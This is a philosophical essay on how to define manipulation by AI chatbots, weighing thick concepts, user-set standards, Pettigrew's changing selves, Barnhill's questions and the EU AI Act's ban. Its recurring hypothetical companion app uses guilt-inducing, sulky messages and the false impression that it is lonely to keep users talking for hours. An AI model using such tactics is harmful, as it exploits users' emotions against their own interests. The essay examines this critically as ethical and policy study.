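In his 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, the philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "thick concepts" for words that both describe and evaluate, such as "brutal" and "courageous". He was sceptical that the description could be separated from the evaluation. We apply "brutal" to new cases by seeing what is objectionable about them, and someone who had no idea why people object to brutality would not know which new cases to include. If "manipulative" is a thick concept, the same may be true of it. For example, people complain about a companion app's sulky replies when they say goodbye without first finding such replies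 on a list of manipulative tactics.

However, Williams also thought that an outsider could learn to use such a word without sharing the values behind it, much as an anthropologist can learn what a community regards as blasphemy. Similarly, two people who disagree about how much guilt is too much could both follow a rulebook that sets a limit, and they might label the same messages as manipulative. But the definition would still contain a standard that someone had to choose, and people who rejected that standard would have no reason to accept the verdicts.

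"Manipulation" may not be a thick concept. Jongepier and Klenk mention that researchers manipulate participants in experiments that ethics boards have approved. They also repeat Wood's example of a politician whom we might applaud for silencing a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of having guards remove him. Someone who thinks the concept is thick could reply that we applaud her for choosing the milder of two bad options. That seems plausible for the heckler, but less so for experiments that people have agreed to take part in.

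The other idea comes from W. B. Gallie, who argued in 1956 that some concepts are essentially contested, meaning that disputes about their proper use never end and are nonetheless reasonable. His examples included art and democracy. He gave seven conditions, which "manipulation" meets only in part:

- **The concept is evaluative.** Manipulation is, in ordinary speech, but Gallie was thinking of valued achievements, and manipulation is usually a fault. Later writers have extended his idea to things people condemn.
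- **It is complex, and people can weigh its parts differently.** This fits well. In an unpublished experiment by Klenk, Sunny Xun Liu and Jeff Hancock, people agreed that stories like Othello's described manipulation. They disagreed about whether this was because the victim had been deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced.
- **It is open to change as circumstances change.** This fits too, as the arguments about algorithms show.
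- **Each side knows that others dispute its use.** Philosophers know this. People who accuse their relatives of manipulation may not.
- **All sides take their use from a shared model.** Iago comes close, since Noggle and Klenk both start from him.
- **Competition between the rival uses helps to keep up or develop what the model achieved.** This fails. Rival democrats each try to carry on something they admire, but nobody is trying to carry on Iago's work.

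Manipulation falls short of good persuasion or good decision-making, and that standard might be a better candidate for what Gallie called an essentially contested concept. People admire it and want more of it, but some give more weight to calm and others to sympathy. If they will always disagree about the standard, they will also disagree about what counts as manipulation, at least outside clear cases like Iago's.

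A simpler explanation for some of these disputes, in line with Cohen's warning, is that people use one word for two things. People who disagree about whether the exercise coach manipulates its user may be able to settle the matter by using a different word for each meaning. This won't always work, because two people can agree that manipulation means causing more fear than a situation warrants and still disagree about the stop-smoking chatbot.

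### How much should a smoker fear?

The stop-smoking chatbot's pictures do not change how accurate its users' beliefs are, and the pictures are clearly relevant to deciding whether to smoke. Judging them by Noggle's ideals therefore mainly requires deciding how much fear is appropriate.

A smoker's risk of disease doesn't determine how much fear is right. Fear should arguably rise with the risk, so a man of 60 who has smoked a packet a day since school has more to fear than a student who smokes at parties, although the chatbot shows both of them the same lungs. But two people with the same chance of the same disease may differ in how much pleasure they would give up to avoid it, and there is no formula for converting a probability into an amount of fear.

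One might say instead that people should be frightened enough to act on what they know. By that standard, many smokers are not frightened enough, and the pictures help. The ancient Stoics would have disagreed with both answers, because they regarded all fear as a mistake and thought a wise person avoids danger out of reasoned caution.

The verdict also depends on whose standard we use. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, the pictures are not manipulative if the developers sincerely believe that smokers worry too little, but they are if the developers privately consider them excessive and use them because more people quit. Even excessive fear might not count as manipulation under Barnhill's definition, because fear that makes people stop smoking is typically good for them. For Klenk, it would matter whether the smokers have a right not to be frightened.

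No measurement would settle how frightened the smokers should be, just as none would with the pictures on cigarette packets. In her 2022 chapter, Barnhill expects people to disagree in this way whenever they apply Noggle's definition, because they disagree about which attitudes are appropriate.

### Truth is less disputed than fear

The best reply is that some standards are much less controversial than others. Jongepier and Klenk point out that the norms in a definition may be epistemic (about knowledge and good reasoning) rather than moral. A socialist and a libertarian can both check whether the shop has two jackets left, and both will think customers are better informed if they hear the right number. A definition that relied only on truth would still contain a norm, but people with different values could apply it with much the same results.

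We can judge some emotions unfitting solely because they rest on false beliefs. Othello's jealousy is unfitting because Desdemona has not been unfaithful, whatever we think about how jealous a betrayed husband should be. The companion app's users may feel guilty because they think they are hurting it. If it has no feelings, their guilt rests on a false belief. This may be why the app seems a clearer case of manipulation than the stop-smoking chatbot, whose users are afraid of something real.

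Relevance is harder to judge. Noggle includes it among his ideals for belief but admits that no procedure can settle what is relevant. Barnhill gives the example of Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, which built a database of people who might vote for him and the issues they cared about most, then called and wrote to them about his positions on those issues. Even if everything they heard was true, as Barnhill asks us to suppose, they got a partial picture, tilted towards the policies they already liked. But most voters will give a candidate little attention, and perhaps this was a good way to use it. To choose between these views, we need to know how broadly informed a voter ought to be, which is a question about citizenship as much as about knowledge.

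The same problem affects health information. The Stanford entry notes that nutrition labels may lead people to choose food for health rather than taste. Even if every number on a label is correct, whether the label draws attention to the right thing depends on how much health should matter when choosing food.

The reply is weakest on emotion, because people can have all the facts right and still disagree about how strongly to feel. It succeeds for false statements and for emotions that depend on them, but these are mostly cases of deception, which developers can look for without a theory of manipulation. Developers wanted a definition of manipulation for the other cases, such as guilt, fear and selective emphasis, where the standards are still disputed.

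### Who gets to set the standard

If a definition has to contain a standard, the people who write it may put in their own tastes. Sarah Skwire made this charge against *Phishing for Phools*, a 2015 book by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. According to a review from the Cato Institute, they use "phishing" to mean getting people to do things that benefit the phisher but not the target. Their examples include Cinnabon, an airport chain that attracts customers with the smell of its 880-calorie cinnamon rolls, and funeral directors who arrange their coffins so that grieving families choose an expensive velvet-lined one.

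In *Cinnabon, Caskets, Catfood, and the Tyranny of Experts*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Skwire accuses Akerlof and Shiller of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than they are. She notes that they don't mention the bakery at Whole Foods, a more upmarket shop. She also quotes Maud Pember Reeves, who studied poor families in London in 1913. Some of these families spent up to a tenth of their budget on funeral insurance, which better-off people called extravagant. But the families knew that they were likely to lose a child, and that a pauper's funeral lacked dignity. "Who gets to decide?" Skwire asks. The Stanford entry takes her to mean that Akerlof and Shiller suspect manipulation wherever people choose something the two men would not choose themselves.

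According to The New York Review of Books, the two economists think that many people are in severe financial trouble largely because of their own mistaken decisions, which phishers encouraged. It would be strange to insist that none of them made a mistake. But a choice that looks like a mistake may have a purpose an outsider misses. The New Rambler's *A Phool and His Money* suggests that many teenagers start smoking because it signals power and status, and that smoking later becomes part of who they are.

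Skwire's criticism is strongest against anyone who infers manipulation only from what a person chose. We can ask whether a funeral director lied about the cheaper coffins, or hinted that only a heartless son would buy one, without having any opinion about which coffin is better. Her criticism is weaker as an argument against standards in general, because she also has a standard, which is that the family planning the funeral should decide what a decent funeral is.

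## The view that the influenced person sets the standard

If a definition of manipulation needs a standard, the obvious person to set it is the one being influenced. Skwire gave this answer for funerals, and it could apply to manipulation in general. Influence would be manipulative if it led people away from what they themselves want or worked in ways they reject. A developer would then not need an opinion about how frightened a smoker should be or how long anyone should talk to a companion app. A socialist and a libertarian could disagree about both questions and still reach the same verdict by asking the user.

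### Ways to find out what a person wants

Robert Goodin used an early version of this idea in 1980. Under his test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, influence is manipulative if it is both deceptive and contrary to the person's "putative will". Noggle explains the putative will as the decision the person would have made without the influence. We can try to predict that decision without judging whether it would have been a good one. But honest argument also changes what people decide. A patient who was about to take a drug may decide against it, contrary to his putative will, after a doctor describes its side effects. Goodin needs the deception condition to separate manipulation from persuasion, so his test misses nagging and most guilt trips.

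Allen Wood's 2014 account concerns how people choose rather than what they choose. On this account, manipulation disrupts the ways of choosing that people would endorse if they thought about it clearly and without error. Most people would endorse changing their minds in response to a good argument, so the doctor is not a manipulator. Few would endorse choosing how to spend their evenings out of guilt about a chatbot, so the companion app probably is one.

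Another version comes from the debate about nudges, in which the economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2008 that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, gives the example of Luke, who has heart disease, sometimes forgets his medicine and is very glad that his doctor texts him reminders. Sunstein compares such nudges to a satnav, which may find a better route than the driver would but leaves the driver to choose the destination. He and Thaler meant their standard as a test of good nudges, not as a definition of manipulation, but one could adapt it by counting influence as manipulative when people would not judge themselves better off for it.

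Asking people beforehand would be simpler. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a view on which open manipulation is ethical if a person makes a voluntary, informed decision to join something that they expect to change their behaviour. Carroll and colleagues go further and argue that influence a person knows about and meaningfully assents to is persuasion, not manipulation. Both views need the consent to be genuine, and the Stanford entry notes that people commonly think manipulation makes consent invalid. We therefore can't rely on a user's consent to a companion app's methods until we know that nobody manipulated the user into giving it, which already requires a test for manipulation.

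Carroll and colleagues also suggest asking about meta-preferences, people's preferences about which preferences to have or how they should change. A social media company could ask users how much time they would want to spend on its platform next month, and have its recommender system take the answer into account. Later it could ask whether they approve of any change since then. An advantage of this approach is that it relies on what users actually say. But Carroll and colleagues accept that it would not avoid value judgements entirely. Some users want to spend less time on a platform than its owner would like, and some meta-preferences may be wrong to respect, such as a request for videos that will make the user hate his neighbours.

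### Half an hour in January, three hours in March

Suppose a companion app asks a new user in January how long she wants to spend on it each day, and she says at most 30 minutes. In March she spends three hours a day. The app asks whether she approves of the change, and she says she does, because in January she didn't know how much she would enjoy the conversations.

By her January standard, the app has led her to do something she didn't want, but by her March standard she has nothing to complain about. We could instead ask what she would want if she were thinking clearly and making no mistakes. If she stays because she believes the app is lonely without her, and would go back to half an hour if she learned that it isn't, this idealised standard matches her January standard. But if she knows exactly what the app is and still prefers it to watching television, it may match her March standard.

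There are reasons to use either answer as the standard. She gave her January answer before the app could influence it, but by March she understood the subject. We can't determine from her own preferences which answer should count, so whoever applies the test has to decide.

Sometimes the decision is easy. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media at lunchtime. He knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty, and that after he logs off he will again think five would have been better. Pettigrew observes that people tend to side with the earlier preference in such cases, because the later one lasts only as long as the temptation. They do so less readily when the change is lasting and profound, as when someone becomes a parent. So it matters whether our user approves of the three hours only during a conversation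 or also at breakfast the next day. A developer could find out by asking her at both times.

If her approval turns out to be lasting, it may not help to ask which preferences she would prefer to have. Pettigrew points out that these higher-order preferences often change with the ordinary ones. In January she may have wanted to be someone who doesn't need a chatbot, and in March to be someone who appreciates one. "Approve" is also ambiguous. Killmister notes in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that some theories of autonomy require people to want the desire they act on, others require them to see it as a reason, and others only that they don't feel alienated from it. The user might see the app's companionship as a good reason to log on and still wish she didn't want it so much.

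### Weighing earlier selves against later ones

One could require people to approve of the influence both before and after it. The companion app would then fail, because the user would have refused in January. But Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, argues that people can approve at both times of something that is bad for them. He imagines a childless man who values becoming a parent at 128 and staying childless at 120. If the man adopts a child, he will become much less satisfied with life, and will value being a parent at 12 and being childless at 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, but he would surely be better off childless.

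Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a series of selves who have to make decisions together. Each self puts a number on how much it values a possible life, and the person takes a weighted average. A nudge is legitimate if the average favours it both before and after the nudge. If the childless man gives three-quarters of the weight to his present self, parenthood scores 99 (three-quarters of 128 plus a quarter of 12) and childlessness scores 120, so it would be wrong to nudge him towards adoption.

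We can apply this to the companion app with some invented numbers. If the user keeps to half an hour, she values that life at 10 in both January and March. If she moves to three hours, she values that life at 4 in January and 20 in March. Let *w* be the share of the weight that she gives to her January self. The three-hour life then scores

4*w* + 20(1 − *w*) = 20 − 16*w*

The half-hour life scores 10 whatever the weights are, so the three-hour life scores higher if *w* is below 0.625. If she gives three-quarters of the weight to her January self, the three-hour life scores 8 and the app fails. If she weights the two selves equally at both times, the three-hour life scores 12 and the app passes, even though the app has done the same things in both cases.

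Pettigrew thinks we should use the weights people set for themselves, but admits these are hard to discover and that many people have never set any. For those people, he would allow a nudge only on strong evidence that they would choose weights that favour it. The calculation also assumes we can compare how strongly different selves value things, which Carroll and colleagues note is disputed.

More worryingly, averaging makes it easier for an app to pass the more powerfully it changes what its users value. If the app made its user so devoted that she valued the three-hour life at 100 in March, that life would score 28 even with three-quarters of the weight on her January values. Pettigrew allows people to give less weight to a future self whose values seem alien to them, but this protects only those who do so.

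The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences that change our core values transformative. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that the criterion gives no unique answer for choices involving such experiences, because people might be happy either way. A similar problem can arise in much smaller choices. In one of Sunstein's earlier examples, Mary prefers her default health plan, which is cheap, but in a parallel world where the default is an expensive plan, she prefers that one. He suggests that we could then investigate people's welfare directly, or look at what informed people typically choose when they have to choose actively. Both suggestions are sensible, but they rely on a theory of welfare or on other people's preferences rather than on Mary's own standard. The same choice between standards arises in formal work on AI systems that can change their users' preferences.

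Even honest argument may be suspect when a choice will change who someone is. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses the philosopher Akhlaghi's argument that people have a right to "revelatory autonomy", that is, to find out who they will become by making such choices themselves. A chatbot that gives a woman excellent reasons to have a child might respect her ability to reason and still violate this right. People who reject the right will regard the same conversation as good advice.

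### How the change came about

We could also look at what happened between January and March instead of comparing the two. Nora Ammann takes this approach in *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of online posts, and her argument also appears in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract. She argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. If the app had cut the user off after 30 minutes every day because of what she said in January, it could have violated the second requirement by ignoring anything she had learned about herself since.

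For Ammann, whether a change in someone's values is legitimate depends on how it happened, not on whether the new values are good. She suggests looking at how far the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Someone who comes to love jazz by going to concerts out of curiosity can do all of this, but someone whom a cult has conditioned to love it can't. Someone who acquires the taste from videos a recommender system shows them is somewhere in between.

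This may be the most practical version of the view. The company can check its logs to see whether the app sent sulky messages when the user tried to leave, and whether she has ever tried to cut down and failed. But someone still has to decide how much control is enough, and Ammann offers her proposal only as a starting point. The user also no longer sets the whole standard. If she is happy to let the app lead her anywhere, the resulting change may still fail Ammann's criterion.

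### When people ask for pressure

The exercise coach is the best case for letting people set their own standard. The user asked for guilt trips and may be glad of them afterwards, so nobody has to decide how guilty a person should feel about a missed run. Letting users set the standard also explains why the coach seems more acceptable than the companion app, although both use guilt. Sunstein describes a similar case in which Ted, a smoker who wishes he could quit, can't bear the graphic pictures on cigarette packets, so he quits and is glad. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had an issue with self-control. The survey was preliminary, but it suggests that many people could use such a coach.

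The coach becomes harder to judge when the user tells it to stop. A user who does this at six o'clock on a wet morning may be showing the reluctance they wanted help with, or may have changed their mind about running. Pettigrew calls a related difficulty the binding problem. If I restrict what I can do later, I may be taking charge of my life as a whole, but I also take options away from my later self. A sensibly designed coach might let users cancel at any time but, if they cancelled just before a run, ask that evening whether they still want to stop. Most users would probably accept giving their calmer self some priority in this way.

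The view is much less convincing when pressure has shaped the person's wishes. Suppose a woman's parents have told her since childhood that she is selfish. She asks a chatbot to make her feel guilty whenever she spends an evening on herself instead of visiting them. She knows how it works, consents to it, and approves of it in both January and March. She gives the same answers as a satisfied user of the exercise coach, but many people would feel that something has gone wrong.

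In a more extreme example from Pettigrew, a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a man to adopt a child. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad of what the government did, even after he learns about its methods. Sunstein acknowledges this kind of worry and cites the end of Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother. But Sunstein still thinks that whether people approve of the outcome is highly relevant.

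### What counts as an error

It isn't clear that Wood's condition solves this problem. The woman might reject the guilt trips if she were lucid and free of error, but she may not have made an error. She knows how often she visits her parents and how lonely they are. Whether she is selfish depends on how much a daughter owes her parents, which people disagree about. If we say she is wrong to think herself selfish, we are relying on our own view of what families owe each other.

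The same problem arises with reasoning. Pettigrew considers someone who pays £140 a month into a pension. The government could nudge him into paying £200, but he prefers to pay less because he cares very little about his retired self. Under the "as judged by themselves" test, as Pettigrew interprets it, we ask what he would say if he had all the evidence and no irrational ways of thinking. But economists and philosophers disagree about whether caring so little about one's future is irrational. Pettigrew concludes that we should nearly always use the nudged person's own idea of rationality, although we may correct it if it rests on misleading evidence.

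That is a reasonable way to respect the saver, but it doesn't help the woman. Her parents' pressure shaped her idea of what she owes them, so if we use that idea to decide what counts as an error, we find none. If we use a different idea, she no longer sets the standard. The idealised version works best for plain factual mistakes, such as believing that a chatbot is lonely.

Some people also seem to be manipulated without making any error by their own standards. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines Jacques, who believes in God and is convinced that without God he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who hopes to inherit his money, gives him the strongest arguments for atheism. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin uses this case to argue that manipulation need not bypass or subvert reason. The case is also a problem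 for Wood's condition, because Jacques decided by careful reflection, a method he would presumably endorse.

A defender could ask instead whether Jacques would have agreed to let someone with James's motives influence him. Jacques would surely have refused. Pettigrew recommends a similar change to the nudge test, asking people whether they are glad that someone nudged them as well as whether they are glad of their choice. But the defender's question makes the verdict depend on the influencer's motives, which are hard to establish for a chatbot.

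### Whether the individual should have the last word

Relational theorists of autonomy, many of them feminist philosophers, challenge the idea that autonomy depends only on what an individual endorses. They argue that people's ability to run their own lives depends on their relationships and social circumstances. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected several such accounts in their 2000 book *Relational Autonomy*. Some relational theorists would say that a woman whose family taught her to put herself last may lack autonomy in this part of her life, even if she sincerely approves of putting herself last.

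These accounts also suggest that the companion app user's approval in March may be weaker evidence that all is well, even though nobody has lied to her and she can log off whenever she likes. If her three hours a day on the app have replaced evenings with friends, she may have lost the people who would have told her she was overdoing it.

Individualists can reply that this argument is easy to abuse, because parents or officials could use it to overrule a woman who has thought the matter over and simply finds her friends tiresome. But relational theorists can point out that other people also influenced her answer, including the company that built the app.

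A developer can't settle this by asking the user, because the dispute is partly about how much her answer should count. If she wants her family to have a say, the developer can respect that as her own wish. But if she wants to decide alone and her family thinks the app has taken her away from them, the developer has to decide whether to count their view.

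## The view that a definition should be chosen for its purpose

Someone has to decide what a chatbot may do, even if neither philosophers nor users can supply a standard that everyone accepts. Some writers think this would be easier if we stopped looking for one correct definition of manipulation and asked what we need a definition for. A regulator who fines companies, an engineer who trains a chatbot and a psychologist who measures influence could then use different definitions without any of them being mistaken.

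### A word that may have no common core

In 1995 the philosopher Felicia Ackerman gave a reason to think that manipulation has no single correct definition. She listed features that people associate with manipulation, including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, she thought that none of these features is necessary or sufficient for influence to be manipulative. Nagging, for example, involves no deception, and a con artist may apply no pressure. Cohen's cluster of typical features is a more elaborate version of the same idea.

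Ackerman applied the philosopher William Alston's term "combinatorial vagueness" to the word "manipulative". Several things matter to whether an act is manipulative, and we have no rule for which combinations are enough. "Tall" is vague in a simpler way, because only height matters but people don't become tall at any exact height. Two people could agree on exactly how deceptive, pushy and shrewd a sales pitch was and still disagree about whether it was manipulative, without either of them misusing the word.

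Jongepier and Klenk add some doubts about the method philosophers use. Someone proposes a set of conditions, and others look for a case that meets them but isn't manipulation, or one that is manipulation but doesn't meet them. Counterexamples will eventually rule out any feature that isn't strictly necessary, and the features that remain may not tell us much. The method also relies on intuitions about cases, and it isn't clear whose intuitions should count. Most of those in the literature belong to philosophers from rich Western democracies. A host who presses a guest three times to take more food is being polite in some places and pushy in others. Surveys could collect a wider range of intuitions, but surveys of laypeople may not reveal much about manipulation if it turns out to be a technical concept that takes some expertise to grasp.

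Jongepier and Klenk think manipulation can be studied without an exact boundary, just as geologists study mountains though nobody can say exactly where a hill becomes a mountain. Iago is a clear case of a manipulator, and we can learn from clear cases. This is a fair point about research, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to enforce a rule, because disputes tend to arise over borderline cases.

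The encyclopedia distinguishes "principled" from "pragmatic" sceptics. Principled sceptics such as Ackerman and Cohen think no traditional definition can capture the concept. Pragmatic sceptics think only that we can do practical or theoretical work without agreeing on one. The pragmatic position is easier to defend because it would hold even if someone found a perfect definition.

### What a definition is for

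In a 2000 paper about gender and race, the philosopher Sally Haslanger proposed a way to choose definitions. She asked what legitimate purposes a concept could serve and which version of it would serve them best, rather than what people already mean by the word. She wanted concepts that would help identify and fight injustice, even if they differed from the ones people ordinarily use.

Haslanger's question is easy to apply to manipulation, though she was not writing about it. Suppose an engineer wants to flag conversations for a colleague to read. A false alarm wastes only a few minutes, so the engineer can use a broad definition, even if it also covers jokes and sad stories. Kenton and colleagues accepted a definition that was probably too broad for a similar reason. If a false alarm could cost a company millions, a narrower definition makes more sense.

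The European Commission reasons in this way about the EU's AI Act, which bans some manipulative AI systems. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in 2025, cite these fines as one reason to interpret the ban narrowly. A larger fine is a reason to be more careful about what we call manipulation in the law that imposes it, but it isn't evidence of what manipulation is.

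Purpose can't be the only consideration, however. If it were, a regulator who wanted to discourage long conversations could define "manipulation" as any conversation over an hour long. Sunstein asks what people are disagreeing about when they disagree about what manipulation means. Usage and intuitions diverge, so ordinary usage or the majority's intuitions may not settle the question. He suggests that defining such a word is something like interpretation as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin understood it. For Dworkin, a good interpretation has to fit most of the existing practice and, among the interpretations that fit, should show the practice in its best light. A definition based on length doesn't fit, because nobody thinks a long talk with a friend is manipulative just because it is long.

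More than one definition of manipulation can still fit. The abstract of *Defining Manipulation* (2025), which has the same title as the first chapter of Sunstein's book, begins by stating that there is no single definition. It then defines manipulation in terms of people's capacity for reflection and deliberation, much as Sunstein did in 2015, but recommends this definition only as an understanding that captures many cases.

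### Naming the trouble instead

Barnhill thinks that practical debates about online influence may not need the label "manipulation". She gives three reasons for philosophers to resist the temptation to perfect their accounts of manipulation, use the best one to decide which cases "really" are manipulation, and then explain what is wrong with those. First, philosophers may never agree on the best account, and bringing rival accounts to a policy debate could make it more confused. Second, the questions that matter in practice are whether some form of influence is a problem, how it is a problem, and who should do something about it. Third, a tidy account might exclude the cases that people were worried about.

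If philosophers agreed that manipulation has to be covert, an advertisement that openly stirs up racist fear would no longer count as manipulation. Barnhill says it would be "a kind of practical ethics malpractice" if everyone stopped examining the advertisement because a journalist had used the wrong word for it. If they went on examining it anyway, it is hard to see what they would have gained by first deciding whether it was manipulation.

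She suggests treating an accusation of manipulation as a sign that something may be wrong, and then asking specific questions. Is the influence covert? Does it include false claims, or mislead people without them? Does it give people one-sided information? Does it play on psychological weaknesses? Does it cause emotional reactions, and if so, are they appropriate, "and according to whom?"

These questions would help the company behind the companion app. Users can see the app's messages and usually know what they are being urged to do, so the messages are not covert. The messages may contain no false statements, but they can mislead users into thinking that leaving hurts the app, and they use guilt to keep people talking. An engineer can work out what to change from these answers, but not from the label "manipulative" alone.

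The answers to some of the questions still depend on disputed standards. One is whether an influence fails to engage people in reflection and, if so, whether reflection "is called for in this context". But Barnhill's approach separates these questions from ones that anyone can settle by reading transcripts, so people can see how much of their disagreement is about values.

She also wants us to look beyond individuals. When people say that a foreign government manipulated an election, they may mean that it influenced a process it ought to have stayed out of. Fake accounts can make a candidate look more popular than they are, and because popularity attracts support, the candidate may then become more popular. If millions of voters put their questions to the same campaign chatbot, it might change the public debate in a way that no test of a single conversation would detect.

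Finally, Barnhill warns that calling influence manipulative doesn't settle how to judge it or whether to prevent it. Manipulative influence may be harmless, like a white lie. It may be objectionable but justified, as some manipulative public health campaigns might be. It may even be unjustified and still not something anyone should prevent. For example, people disagree about whether a social media company should remove misleading political advertisements, partly because some don't want the company to decide what is true in politics.

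### Deriving the wrong from other rights

Another way to do without a definition is to explain the wrong of manipulation in terms of other rights. Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, notes that most philosophers explain the wrong in non-moral terms, for instance by saying that manipulation makes people reason badly. Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right of the person's, such as a right not to be misled. On this view, we can ask which rights people have without knowing where manipulation begins.

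Gibert's argument rests on cases that Parmer (2024) describes in a reply, *Manipulation in Work and Play*. A saleswoman shows a customer the expensive suits first so that he will be willing to pay more for a tie. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, and the opponent starts to take foolish risks. A negotiator plays on a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to get him to surrender. Gibert thinks these people manipulate others without wronging them at all. If she is right, making someone reason worse can't be what makes manipulation wrong.

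On this view, the important question about the companion app is whether users have a right to end a conversation without interference, or a right not to be misled about what the app feels. The shopping assistant is harder to criticise because it told the truth, although someone could argue that customers have a right to decide without being hurried.

Parmer doubts that this makes things any easier. People argue about rights at least as much as about definitions, and one of the disputed rights is a right not to be manipulated. If manipulation has some essential feature that wrongs people, they probably have a right against it, and we can only find out whether it has such a feature by asking what manipulation is. He also considers a case in which Molly wants to date Tom, who is not tall. She truthfully tells him that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men, so that he will conclude Sue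 isn't interested. Gibert explains the wrong by saying that Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of such rights, so she can add a new right whenever she needs one to explain a case.

He also disputes the cases. Many people do object to hard bargaining and to lawyers who choose an expert witness for his charm. Even if such tactics are acceptable, that may be because competitors share conventions that allow them. A taunt that is accepted in a basketball game would still be wrong at a hospital bedside. This seems right, and it suggests that companies can't defend a companion app by comparing it to a tough negotiator, because users don't think of their conversations with it as a contest.

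Parmer's first objection shows that Gibert's view isn't neutral, since a libertarian and a socialist will draw up different lists of rights. But a regulator doesn't need a complete list. Many countries already give people a right not to be defrauded, and some also recognise a right not to be deceived. Where people already accept a right, they can apply it to chatbots without waiting for a theory of manipulation.

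### A legal right with rough edges

Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, takes a similar approach to the law. He believes that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, but he sees a serious risk that a legal right would be too vague or too broad. He would therefore begin by prohibiting the most egregious practices. He compares the worst manipulators to thieves because they take people's time and money without consent.

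Sunstein gives examples in his Guardian article *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (2025). Companies hide important terms in small print, enrol customers in schemes that cost money and do nothing for them, and make it easy to subscribe but very hard to cancel. Some quote a low price, then add charges once the customer has all but decided to buy. He thinks the worst cases are those in which people unknowingly commit themselves to terms they would otherwise have refused. One of his proposed rules would forbid companies from billing people on terms they did not actively agree to, unless it is clear that they would have agreed if asked.

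People with very different values could apply most of this rule with the same results. A socialist and a libertarian can both check the records to see whether a customer ticked a box. They might disagree about whether she would have agreed to the deal, but they can make that prediction without judging whether the deal was good for her. The rule does rest on the value judgement that people shouldn't pay for things they didn't agree to, but Sunstein made that judgement when he wrote the rule, so officials don't have to make it again in every case.

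But the rule leaves out most of what people worry about in chatbots. None of the five cases involves a hidden charge. Similar rules could cover some of them. For instance, a rule could require a companion app to end a conversation the first time a user asks. But it is hard to see how such a rule could cover the stop-smoking chatbot, since the dispute is about how frightening its pictures should be.

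Sunstein accepts that the right is unfinished. He compares it to the right to privacy in 1890, when the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed it without being entirely clear about what it covered. Later rules against surveillance and the disclosure of private facts developed from their idea. He thinks that protecting consumers and investors is urgent, but that lawmakers should be cautious in politics. That order is sensible, though it means that rules for the campaign chatbot would come later.

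### The European Union's ban

The EU has chosen a much more general rule. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German network regulator. It prohibits companies from selling or using an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
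- These have the objective or the effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
- As a result, people take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes someone "significant harm", or is reasonably likely to.

The rule combines several of the usual criteria. Subliminal techniques are hidden, an impaired ability to decide is close to bypassed rational agency, and the last condition is about harm. The Act doesn't define "manipulative". The Commission's first proposal covered only subliminal techniques. The final text added manipulative and deceptive ones after amendments from the European Parliament, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

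Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, complained about the missing definitions while legislators were still working on the text. They proposed looking for techniques that earn the system reward during training, that it uses as if planning for an outcome, and that people are largely unaware of. They admitted that covertness is only a proxy, since it misses open guilt trips. Their proposals also show how hard it is to define the terms separately, because they defined an informed decision as one that involves comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI system's influence, and no manipulation. This definition is circular if a regulator must judge whether a technique is manipulative partly by asking whether it stops people from making informed decisions.

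The Commission's guidelines now fill some of the gaps. Its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The guidelines define purposefully manipulative techniques as ones that "are designed or objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy and free choices. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend this. The Commission notes that a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or because they earn it good ratings. The companion app can therefore still fall under the ban even if nobody planned its messages. However, manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" doesn't count if the provider has taken appropriate steps against any significant harm that is likely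 to result.

To decide whether a technique impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, officials need some idea of what that person is like. The Commission borrows one from consumer law, where the average consumer is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Courts have to judge for themselves how such a person would typically react, rather than rely on a statistical average, so the standard is partly about how careful people ought to be. It became somewhat more realistic in 2024, when the Court of Justice made clear that an average consumer may have cognitive biases. When a system tailors its messages to each user, officials may also consider the effect on particular individuals.

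The ban doesn't apply to "lawful persuasion", and this part of the guidelines gives the Commission's clearest account of good influence. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it should be open about the AI system's objectives, give relevant and accurate information and help people to evaluate it. Manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense, whereas persuasion aligns the interests of both sides. In one of the examples, a company manipulates customers if it secretly reads their emotions so that it can offer higher prices when they are most likely to pay, but persuades them if it analyses their emotions with their knowledge in order to give them better support.

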